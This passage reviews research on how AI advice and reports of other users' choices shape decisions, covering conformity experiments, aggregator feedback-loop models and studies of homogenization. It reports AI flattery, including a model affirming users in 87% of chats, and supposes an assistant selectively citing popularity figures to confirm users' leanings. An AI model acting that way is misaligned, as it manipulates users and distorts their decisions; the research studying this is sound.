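The 260 participants in Japan each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, read the advice and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models that were each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions.

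Three AIs helped more than one did. Final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and by a similar amount on the dating task, but it did not clearly rise on the reoffending task. Five AIs did not help significantly more than one. All five had learned from the same 500 cases, so the extra two may have added little new information.

Whether the AIs agreed mattered more. The table shows what participants did when most of a three-AI panel disagreed with their first answer.

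| Task | Switched, all three AIs agreed | Switched, two of three agreed | Kept a correct answer, all three wrong | Kept a correct answer, two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. On the income task, participants corrected 90% of their errors when all three AIs were right and 46% when only two were. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize when the AIs agreed, and models tend to agree on clear-cut cases. Part of the difference may therefore come from how clear-cut the cases were rather than from the pressure of a unanimous panel.

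Most participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be right, while a few felt they had to go along with it. In a second experiment with 88 more people, making the AIs sound more human did not change accuracy on average.

These AIs gave their own predictions and did not report what any person had done. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a norm message. Each participant chatted with five AI agents that spoke in favour of giving to a children's charity. The agents either matched the participant in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation or had randomly chosen identities that differed from the participant's. Participants could give up to $5 of their own payment. Average donations rose from $0.23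 to $1.04 with similar agents and from $0.16 to $0.38 with different ones, though the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

Several participants said they felt pressure to donate because everyone else in the chat was doing so, even though the others were software agents. The experiment had only 29 participants and no group that decided without agents, so it cannot show how large the effect is, or even whether the apparent norm caused it. The agents also argued for donating, and good arguments can persuade people without any majority. Feng and colleagues warn that the same method could be used to manipulate people. An assistant that truthfully reports what 700 real savers did is different, but its users might feel similar pressure.

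Fear of regret could also lead people to choose what their peers chose. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked participants to imagine being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. Participants expressed more regret if the consultant had gone against the office's usual practice. Similarly, a saver might choose plan A because a bad result would hurt less if most people had made the same choice.

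### How readily people follow an AI's advice

An assistant would usually give a popularity figure as part of its advice, so the figure's effect also depends on how much people follow that advice in general. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three-quarters of participants who asked GPT-4o for personal advice later said they had followed it, but so did 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted with the model about hobbies and interests. Asking for personal advice therefore added only about 16 percentage points, and all of these figures are self-reported.

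Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not clearly more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60% said they had followed even high-stakes advice. Yet two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

By contrast, neither AI nor human advice changed what people gave in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, which had 572 people, including the human advisers. The evidence for no effect is weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible. The model's behaviour may explain part of the result. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97, it allocated everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving well under half on average, and it affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for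 human advisers.

A model that adapts its advice in this way might do the same with popularity information. It could mention the 700 to a user who already leans towards plan A and leave them out for one who prefers plan B. Everything it said would be true, but the figure would mostly confirm what users already thought.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had an assistant truthfully tell people what its own users had chosen, and there may be no such trial yet. The closest is the restaurant experiment, in which a business volunteered accurate figures about its own customers. Orders rose a little, and diners were happier with their meals. The chain kept displaying the rankings afterwards.

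A savings plan is a harder test of peer information than a meal, because a saver may need five years to discover a mistake, while diners know within the hour whether they like a dish and can order something else next time. The plaque also came without any advice on what to order.

Researchers could still borrow from the designs above. Following Cai and colleagues, one group of savers would hear plan A mentioned first without any count, to separate the effect of the 700 from that of the plan's name. Following Beshears and colleagues, the assistant could truthfully vary the figure. If 66% of users aged 30 to 34 took plan A, and 72% of those aged 30 to 39 did, it could tell a 32-year-old either number, chosen at random. Any difference in what savers then chose would show how much the size of the majority matters, provided they do not care which age range the assistant used.

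## What happens when the assistant's reports shape the choices it counts

When an assistant tells savers that 700 of 1,000 earlier users chose plan A, some may choose it for that reason, and their choices are then counted in the next figure. This is a feedback loop, in which an aggregator's output changes the choices it later counts. Even a small effect on each saver can matter, because it recurs with every new count.

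How much the loop distorts the count depends on how users respond to the reported figure. Suppose two plans are equally good, the assistant always reports the latest 1,000 choices, and plan A got 700 of them only because it was listed first that month. Four-fifths of users ignore the figure and split evenly. If the other fifth choose plan A with a probability equal to its reported share, the next three counts will average 540, 508 and 502, so the error soon fades. If that fifth choose whichever plan is ahead, the next count and every later one will be about 600, and plan A will keep its lead even though nobody has learned anything in its favour.

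The loop can also occur through training if users repeat what an assistant told them and the provider trains the next model on those users' writing.

### Averaging without an assistant

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this loop for beliefs rather than choices. They start from DeGroot learning, a rule of thumb that the American statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. At each step, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, including their own:

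pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t),

where pᵢ(t) is person i's belief at step t and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose two savers estimate what plan B charges for a withdrawal in year three. Saver 1 thinks £60 and saver 2 thinks £120. In each round, saver 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to their own current estimate and 0.2 to saver 2's. Saver 2 gives 0.4 to saver 1's estimate and 0.6 to their own. After one round their estimates are £72 and £96, and they eventually agree on £80. Saver 1's first estimate has a weight of 0.667 in the consensus because saver 2 gives saver 1's estimates twice the weight that saver 1 gives saver 2's.

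The model assumes that everyone's first estimate is equally reliable, so the best way to combine the two estimates is to give each a weight of 0.5, for an average of £90. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the consensus and this average the learning gap, which here is £10. The gap measures wasted information rather than error, so the consensus can still be correct by luck, as it would be if plan B really charges £80.

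Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a result by Golub and Jackson that people in large groups who average each other's beliefs can end up close to the truth, as long as nobody has too many connections. An assistant that everyone consults would not meet this condition, because it is connected to everyone.

### Adding the assistant

Acemoglu and colleagues add an aggregator with two equations, one for its output a(t) and one for people's beliefs:

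a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t)

The training weights αᵢ add up to 1 and determine how much each person's belief counts in the assistant's training data. Someone who posts a lot may have a high weight. The reliance βᵢ is the weight that person i gives to the assistant. The refresh parameter ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of its previous output the assistant keeps, so a low value means fast updating. The assistant's first output is the average of the original estimates, weighted by αᵢ.

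Suppose both savers have a reliance of 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and the training weights are equal. The assistant's first output is £90, the efficient answer. But by then the savers have talked and their estimates average £84, so its next two outputs are £87 and about £85. Everyone eventually settles on £83.70. The learning gap has shrunk from £10 to £6.30, but the assistant has moved away from the efficient answer because it kept retraining on beliefs that already favoured saver 1.

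A general formula gives the same result. The weights of the original estimates in the consensus are

(α + zT) / (1 + the sum of z's entries), where z = (1 − ρ)α[I − (I − B)T]⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix and B has the reliances on its diagonal. For the two savers, z is about (1.54, 0.96), and saver 1's weight is (0.5 + 1.618)/3.5, or 0.605.

If saver 1 supplies most of the training data, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, saver 1's weight in the consensus rises to 0.753. The savers then settle on £74.80, leaving a gap of £15.20, which is larger than it would be without the assistant. The assistant can therefore reduce the distortion or enlarge it. The table shows saver 1's weight in the consensus at three refresh speeds, compared with 0.667 without an assistant and an efficient value of 0.5.

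| Training weights (saver 1, saver 2) | Fast, ρ = 0.1 | Medium, ρ = 0.5 | Slow, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.549 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.509 | 0.457 | 0.267 |

An assistant that updates slowly stays close to its first output, so it preserves the training weights, good or bad. Slow updating protects the original estimates from the savers' lopsided conversation when the weights are equal, but it preserves the imbalance when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

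### Majorities, minorities and the speed of updating

A real provider doesn't know who listens to whom or how much each person relies on its assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that would help across a range of situations. They divide people into a majority and a minority, whose members are more likely to talk within their own group than with the other. An improvement is robust if the same training weights narrow the learning gap at every level of segregation in the range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the assistant.

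Acemoglu and colleagues' main result is that some range of training weights gives a robust improvement when updating is slow, with ρ above a certain threshold, but no range does when updating is faster. The proof assumes a good deal of segregation. If the majority is three times as large as the minority, the cases considered must include some in which a link within a group is more than 60 times as likely as one between groups. They say that these bounds simplify the proof and are not necessary.

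The speed of updating can determine whether an assistant reduces or increases the majority's excess influence. Suppose there are 750 majority savers and 250 minority savers, with links nine times as likely within a group as between groups. Without an assistant, the majority's original estimates have 87.5% of the weight in the consensus, although the majority holds only 75% of the information. In this model, training the assistant on both groups in proportion to their size reduces that imbalance if both rely on it equally. But if minority savers give the assistant a weight of 0.8 and majority savers give it only 0.05, the majority's share rises to 90% with fast updating (ρ = 0.1) and falls to 83.3% with slow updating (ρ = 0.9).

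Fast updating does harm here because minority savers have largely replaced their own views with the assistant's, which come mostly from the majority. When the assistant retrains on what these savers now believe, it recovers little of their original information. An assistant that updates slowly still retains some of that information from its first output.

Even so, a fast assistant doesn't always make learning worse. With equal training weights, the assistant helped the two savers at every speed in the table. The theorem means only that a provider can't choose weights in advance and be sure they will help.

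When training leans heavily towards the majority, with more than 90% of the weight in this example, the assistant always makes learning worse, and the gap grows with segregation. Leaning towards the minority to counter majority dominance can help or hurt. In the next table, the majority gets 40% of the training weight, though its efficient share is still 75%. Both groups have a reliance of 0.1, and ρ is 0.5.

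| How many times likelier a link is within a group | Majority's share without the assistant | Majority's share with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 76.7% | 70.3% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 89.8% | 50.4% |

When the groups mix freely, there is almost nothing to correct, so the reweighting overshoots. At moderate segregation, it removes all of the majority's excess influence and overshoots by about 3 percentage points, but the result is still much closer to 75% than it would be without the assistant. When the groups hardly talk, the assistant becomes the main link between them and pulls everyone towards its own figure of 40%. A provider would therefore need to know how segregated its users are to tell whether reweighting would help.

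### One aggregator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose majority savers know how early withdrawals work, and minority savers know what plan B pays after five years. Each topic's local aggregator trains only on the group with first-hand knowledge, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. In the model, local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

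The global aggregator fails because it uses the same training weights for both topics. If the majority's beliefs make up 87.5% of the consensus, the minority's make up 12.5%, even on the topic that only the minority understands. Any change that helps one topic hurts the other by the same amount. Suppose instead that there are two local aggregators, both updating at ρ = 0.5, and that each group relies on its own aggregator with weight 0.2 and on the other group's with weight 0.1. The informed group's share of the consensus is then about 93% on the majority's topic and 47% on the minority's.

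Two assumptions make local aggregators look especially good. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero rather than no belief, so they lower the consensus until someone corrects them. The local aggregators also start with information about which group is informed. "Global" here means one set of training weights for every topic, so a single assistant that weighted users differently for each topic would count as local. For example, it could report on plan B's five-year return using only savers who had held the plan that long.

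### What new evidence would change

Everyone in the model gets only one signal, at the start, so the group can at best pool those signals. Real savers keep receiving statements and discovering charges. Jadbabaie, Sandroni and Tahbaz-Salehi (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning, Second Version*, found that people who combine new evidence with simple averaging can learn the truth, even if the most persuasive among them know the least. But an assistant's users also come and go. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) cites work in which averaging becomes quite inefficient in a changing population, because people don't know how precise their contacts' guesses are.

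Outcome information could correct the assistant directly. Suppose that in the two-saver example, account records made up a tenth of the data at each refresh and the savers' beliefs made up the rest. Both savers would eventually agree with the records, whatever the training weights. Any fixed share above zero would have this effect, because the savers' beliefs move towards the records, which don't change in response. But with equal training weights and ρ = 0.5, the remaining error would halve only about every 47 rounds, or every four years if the assistant updated monthly.

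The savers would converge on what the records showed even if the records were wrong, for instance because they omitted everyone who withdrew early and closed the account. The loop can also reduce the evidence about how less popular plans turn out. If 99% of new users choose plan A because of the assistant's reports, only 10 in every 1,000 will provide any evidence about plan B.

Fresh evidence doesn't help if people count old evidence over and over. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), one assistant and its users keep estimating the same quantity, and every participant gets a new measurement each round. Each user treats the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes the user's own, and adds the assistant's confidence to their own. The assistant then learns from these overconfident users. With N − 1 users, the group is certain to settle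 on a false value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the fraction of each user's stated confidence that the assistant accepts, and λ₂ is the fraction of the assistant's confidence that each user accepts. Above this threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs the new measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate. At or below it, everyone learns the truth.

With 100 users, the threshold is a tenth on each side, and with 1,000 it is about 3%. The lower threshold isn't necessarily easier to exceed, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. The danger also depends on users not knowing that the assistant learned from them. In the averaging models, each person's weights add up to 1, so repetition can give some people too much influence but can't increase confidence without limit.

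Even users who understand how the assistant selects information can keep believing false information. Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, study rational people who each bring a new private signal, see a sample of earlier signals and endorse some of them. The platform picks some of the sample at random and the rest in proportion to their endorsements. Up to a point, relying more on endorsements makes people more accurate, because a signal's popularity also reflects what earlier users saw. Beyond a critical point, the group may settle on endorsing mostly wrong signals, because later users see mainly those signals, reasonably believe them and endorse them again.

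At that critical point, average accuracy drops suddenly. A platform could therefore test slightly more emphasis on popularity, see an improvement, and still be close to a sharp drop. Dasaratha and He find that a platform can avoid this by showing mostly random items at first and popular ones later, once independent information has built up. The drop differs from an informational cascade because users' private signals still affect what they endorse.

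### Whether people really average

DeGroot learning assumes that people average the opinions they hear without asking whether two friends got theirs from the same place. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned by Bayes' rule rather than averaging. So averaging describes many people fairly well, but a group of careful reasoners could recognize some of the repetition.

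*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) considers the possibility that language-model agents grow slightly more confident in a claim with each exchange, whether or not it is true. If their average confidence starts at 10% and rises by 2 percentage points a round, they will all be certain after 45 rounds. Averaging, by contrast, can't raise anyone's confidence above the highest starting level in the group. The safeguards that work for averaging might therefore not be enough if savers let their agents compare plans.

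Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that each person's reliance on the assistant stays constant. In practice, a saver who follows its advice and then pays an unexpected charge will probably trust it less. For future work, the researchers suggest letting reliance change, mixing global and local aggregators, and testing the effects of training weights in experiments.

### How other models disagree about speed

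Slow updating is an advantage only if the truth doesn't change. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulate 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour occasionally changes. Each person can investigate, which takes effort and carries some risk of failure, or copy an AI that reflects the population's average knowledge. Copying takes no effort, so people do more of it until too few are investigating. In the long run, about 58% of the population know the best behaviour, the same as if nobody could copy. This is an AI version of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better informed.

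In these simulations, an AI that updates too rarely makes the population less well informed, and the harm is greater when the world changes faster. For savings plans, how often an assistant should update would depend on the question. One that still relied on last year's choices could miss a cut in plan B's interest rate, while an explanation of how withdrawal charges work might stay accurate for years.

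Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, reach a third conclusion, that the speed of retraining does not affect whether errors die out or grow. In their model, people pass errors to each other and to an AI, which learns from them and passes errors back. Errors die out if

(1 − δ)[g(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1,

where δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, κ is the share of AI errors that a filter removes, and g is how much human sharing multiplies errors. The speed of retraining doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose people catch 20% of errors, get 30% of their information from AI and have no filter. Errors then grow only if human sharing multiplies them by more than about 1.36 each round.

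These results are compatible because each model measures a different outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues study how closely a final consensus matches the original evidence, Collins and colleagues study how well people keep up with change, and Bos and Bosi study whether errors shrink. A provider that chose its refresh speed using only one of these models could easily run into the problems described in the others.

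Collins and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues both find ways to improve on a single source that everyone copies. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, people became better informed when they could reject the AI's answer and investigate for themselves. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends these simulations to three AI systems: one that learns from people who investigated, one from people who copied, and one from everybody. Choosing well among the three also made the population better informed, which fits the case for local aggregators.

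### When people stop finding things out

A feedback loop can weaken a count even if nobody's beliefs are distorted. Most of the 700 savers might have taken plan A without reading the charges because the assistant had already given them an answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models learning as effort that informs a person about their own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. When accurate personal advice tells people about their own situation, they make less effort, and general knowledge stops growing. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

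If people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Personal advice then helps little, because good decisions need both kinds of knowledge. Moderately accurate advice can therefore leave people better off than very accurate advice. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, proposes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild shared knowledge, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

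That is a drastic policy to base on a model that doesn't estimate how sharply real people would cut their effort. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), collapse is unlikely if curiosity, professional standards or institutional duties keep people learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts and no overlapping generations, so older people cannot pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the results on stability.

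The same model supports some kinds of reporting about other users, because in it, better pooling of what people have learned always makes them better off. An assistant would add to shared knowledge by telling users about a charge one saver had found in the small print, but it would add almost nothing by reporting how many people took plan A on its advice.

Researchers have little direct evidence of these loops among real users. Qiu and colleagues simulated one with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small and now old OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on four controversial topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized their views. They converged on extreme positions on all four topics. However, they received no new evidence, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority. Their analysis of real ChatGPT conversations gave mixed results on whether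 users' ideas became less varied.

Withholding counts would not remove every feedback loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" between one user and a personalized assistant. The assistant learns the user's past preferences and gives advice that fits them, so the user trusts it more and changes less. An assistant that knew nothing about other users might still keep mentioning plan A to a saver because they once preferred easy access, long after they had built up an emergency fund.

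## Whether AI advice makes people choose and think alike

Feedback loops are one way an assistant can cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of choices, opinions or works across a population. Ordinary advice could have the same effect if the assistant told a million savers much the same thing, even without telling them what other users chose. Several recent studies have measured whether AI reduces variety, and their results look contradictory, partly because they measure different kinds of similarity.

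### Three ways of becoming alike

People can converge on a correct answer, as when savers who misread plan B's charges all learn the true figure. They can converge in taste, so that everyone watches the same films. A population can also lose minority views, so that nobody encounters an uncommon opinion or a little-known fact any more.

The same advice can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose again that plan A is right for the 750 savers in 1,000 who will need their money within five years, and plan B is right for the 250 who can wait. Without advice, 70% of each group choose the right plan. One assistant asks savers when they will need the money, which raises the share choosing correctly to 90% in each group. Another recommends plan A to everybody, and they all take it.

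| | Took plan A | Chose the right plan | Right among those who can wait | Effective number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 600 | 70% | 70% | 1.96 |
| Advice that asks about needs | 700 | 90% | 90% | 1.84 |
| Plan A for everybody | 1,000 | 75% | 0% | 1.00 |

Both assistants make choices more alike and raise average accuracy. But the second leads the 175 savers who would have correctly chosen plan B to choose the wrong plan.

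The last column is a standard measure of variety,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i. It equals the number of options when all are equally popular, and 1 when everybody chooses the same one. Unlike the effective number of judgements, it counts options and says nothing about how much evidence they carry.

Researchers detect convergence on a correct answer by comparing people's errors with and without advice. For matters of taste, they measure how popular each person's choices are, or how much two people's choices overlap. Minority views are harder to track. If opinion splits 60%, 39% and 1%, the effective number of views is 2.05. If the smallest group joins the second, it falls only to 1.96, even though one view has disappeared. Researchers therefore have to check for a rare view directly to know whether it survives.

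### Opposite leanings move closer

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, giving to a stranger or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the decisions, selected at random, they then chose straight away. In the rest, they chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes before choosing.

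Without a chat, the average choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat with the ordinary version of the assistant moved the two groups towards each other by 0.113 and 0.103 standard deviations, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. If savers leaning towards plan A would have put 30% of their money in plan B, and savers leaning towards plan B would have put in 70%, narrowing the gap by a fifth would change those shares to roughly 34% and 66%.

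The gap narrowed even though about 62% of the considerations the assistant raised supported the user's leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more supportive, that share rose to 77% and the gap no longer narrowed significantly. Whether the same models bring people closer together can therefore depend on their instructions.

Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chats would widen the gap, but it narrowed. They had just answered questions about AI flattery, which may have encouraged that prediction. The survey also specified a slightly different measure for the three yes-or-no decisions, and by that measure the gap narrowed by 0.13 rather than 0.22.

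Some of the convergence was on correct answers. In tasks with an objectively right answer, the ordinary chats improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. But the gap narrowed about as much in tasks without one, where nobody can tell whether participants corrected an oversight or adopted the model's opinion. Participants felt more confident about those decisions, but the students in Zurich who saw each other's estimates also felt more confident, even though their group became no more accurate.

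The gap between the two sides' averages also captures only part of the total variety in choices. If the two sides were equally large and the spread within each stayed the same, narrowing the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 would reduce the overall variance of choices by only about 10%. Choices within each side may also have become more or less varied.

One smaller result concerns what participants believed about other people's choices. They guessed how many others had chosen above a certain level, and after an ordinary chat the two sides' guesses were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. The models presumably had no count of the participants' choices, but Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people took the conversation itself as a clue to what others do. Ordinary advice may therefore already work a little like a report about other users.

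People may still look for agreement when they use AI. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an investment experiment with 374 participants, reports that access to a chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it, but also strengthened their tendency to seek confirmation.

### More topics, fewer claims

The best evidence on news comes from an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its website in October and November 2024, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search box, 10,922 saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. The rest saw only the usual results.

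Lee and colleagues sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and called the 14 that reached the most readers "shared information". In the table, each opened article or displayed answer counts as one unit, divided among its topics.

| | Search only | Search with AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units per reader on the 14 shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units per reader on the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
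| Shared topics as a proportion of the total | 50% | 46% |
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 |

Readers with AI answers consumed more information overall, so they had more in common but also read more varied material. The amount of information they had in common rose by 69%, but other information rose by even more. The ten most popular topics fell from 41.1% of all consumption to 36.7%.

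Nearly all of the extra overlap came from answers shown on screen. If only opened articles count, the shared topics reached 36.9% of readers without AI answers and 35.1% with them. Lee and colleagues did not record whether people read the answers, and they inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, not its text. Two readers who saw answers about pensions therefore count as sharing a topic, whether or not those answers gave the same opinion.

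Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied how varied the claims in language models' answers are. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests per topic, and split the answers into about 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims with the same meaning, so that "plan B charges for early withdrawals" and "taking money out of plan B early costs extra" would count as one. They measured variety with the effective number from the savings example, applied to claims.

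The top results of a Google search, up to 40 pages per topic, contained more varied claims than any model's answers. The search results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 15.7% less varied than search. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, instead says that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied.

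The true difference could be larger, because Wright and colleagues' method tends to understate the variety of the search results. But few people read 40 web pages about a topic, so the comparison is between what a large population could find in each source. One person might get more variety from a chatbot's summary than from the first search result. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model that stopped repeating a common myth about withdrawal charges would score lower.

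In three of the four model families, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones. Models also made more varied claims when they could consult web pages, but larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. GPT-5 is now several versions old, so the gap could have since narrowed or closed.

The clearest sign of lost minority views comes from a comparison with Wikipedia. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers on topics from eight countries with the English and local-language articles. The answers drew significantly more on the English article for five of the countries, and significantly more on the local-language article for none. People in those five countries may have written a great deal about an event, but English-speaking users of these models are unlikely to learn what they wrote.

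Both studies can be right. The newspaper added AI answers to an ordinary search, while Wright and colleagues compared chatbots with search as if people used one or the other. A reader might also come across more topics than before but fewer different claims about each.

### Films, books and stories

Matters of taste have no right answer for people to converge on. *The Basic B*** Effect*, by the Columbia Business School researcher Sandra Matz and three colleagues, examines what happens when AI agents choose for people. The first of its two studies used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random ones. In the second, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and GPT-5-mini chose for them from the same lists.

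A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalized one had a description of them. The table gives the difference from the human baseline in standard deviations. "Distinctive" choices are ones few other people make.

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: how distinctive | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: variety of subjects for each person | −0.21 | −0.31 |
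| Films, books, podcasts: how distinctive | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books, podcasts: variety of subjects for each person | +0.29 | no clear difference |

Generic agents consistently favoured popular options, most strongly in the second study. Matz told CBS News that this happens because language models predict whatever is most likely to come next (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). The personalized agents' results show that the most likely choice depends on the information the model has. In the second study, these agents' picks were less mainstream than people's own, although the selection they made for each person was slightly narrower on another measure, which compared numerical representations of the chosen items.

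No agent received a count of other users' choices, but the generic agents behaved much as if they had, because a film that millions of people watched also appears often in the text a model learns from. An assistant can therefore steer users towards popular things without ever mentioning popularity.

However, these agents made the choice themselves. The second study also included something closer to advice, by showing the 348 people the items in random order, in an order set by generic ChatGPT or in one set by a personalized version. The order barely affected how distinctive or varied their own choices were. Order mattered more in Music Lab, where visitors saw download counts and could stop after one song, whereas participants in the second study had to pick at least ten items in each category.

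The clearest example is creative writing, where AI can improve individual pieces while making different people's work more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that AI and people perform about equally well on average in creative tasks, with moderate advantages mainly for GPT-4, so a writer who is short of ideas could benefit from AI's help. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a growing body of evidence for both effects. It cites studies in which AI support reduced the variety of words and meanings across writers, moved users' opinions closer to the model's, and replaced culturally distinct styles with ones more typical of the model's output.

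If a hundred writers all use the same good plot twist, each may have a better story, but their readers, who wanted different stories, are worse off. Nobody loses in the same way when a hundred savers all learn the correct withdrawal charge.

### Index funds and fashionable shares

Becoming alike can also make people better off. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, using data that linked their conversations with the assistant to their trades. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds a small piece of every company in a market, so it spreads risk more widely than a few hand-picked shares do.

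Baldinger measured the benefit as return loss, the expected return that investors give up by spreading their money too little for the risk they take. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, or £43 for every £10,000 invested. It fell by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors, who had the most to gain from becoming more like everyone else.

Baldinger compared investors who used the assistant with people who had not yet started, but the investors chose when to start, and some might have done so because they had just resolved to invest more sensibly. The data have the advantage of showing what people did with their own money over several years. According to Baldinger's PhD supervisor, Gupta (2026, *Your Portfolio on AI*), the data cover all the accounts that customers had linked, including those at other institutions.

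Each investor's portfolio became more varied, but portfolios also became more alike, because two people who buy the same index fund own the same hundreds of companies. The personalized agents in the Facebook study did roughly the opposite, preserving more of the differences between people but narrowing each person's range. Whether a study finds that AI reduces variety can therefore depend on whether it measures variety within each person or between people.

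AI can also lead investors to agree on worse investments. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked several language models for share recommendations every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies, chosen mainly by how much media attention the companies received, and the portfolios did not appear to earn significantly more than comparable shares. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia throughout, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026).

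The results probably differ because people asked different questions. Carlin and colleagues asked for stock picks, while Baldinger's investors also asked about risk, retirement and taxes. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move people closer to what economic theory recommends, with more money in diversified funds, fewer shares as they age and larger emergency savings. Media attention is a rough indicator of popularity, so a model that relies on it to pick shares makes the same mistake as a saver who takes plan A because everyone is talking about it.

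### The effect of the count itself

All of these studies compare AI with no AI, with a search engine or with people's own choices. None gives two groups the same AI advice and adds a true statement about other users for only one group. So they can't show how much popularity information adds to the homogenization that ordinary advice may already cause.

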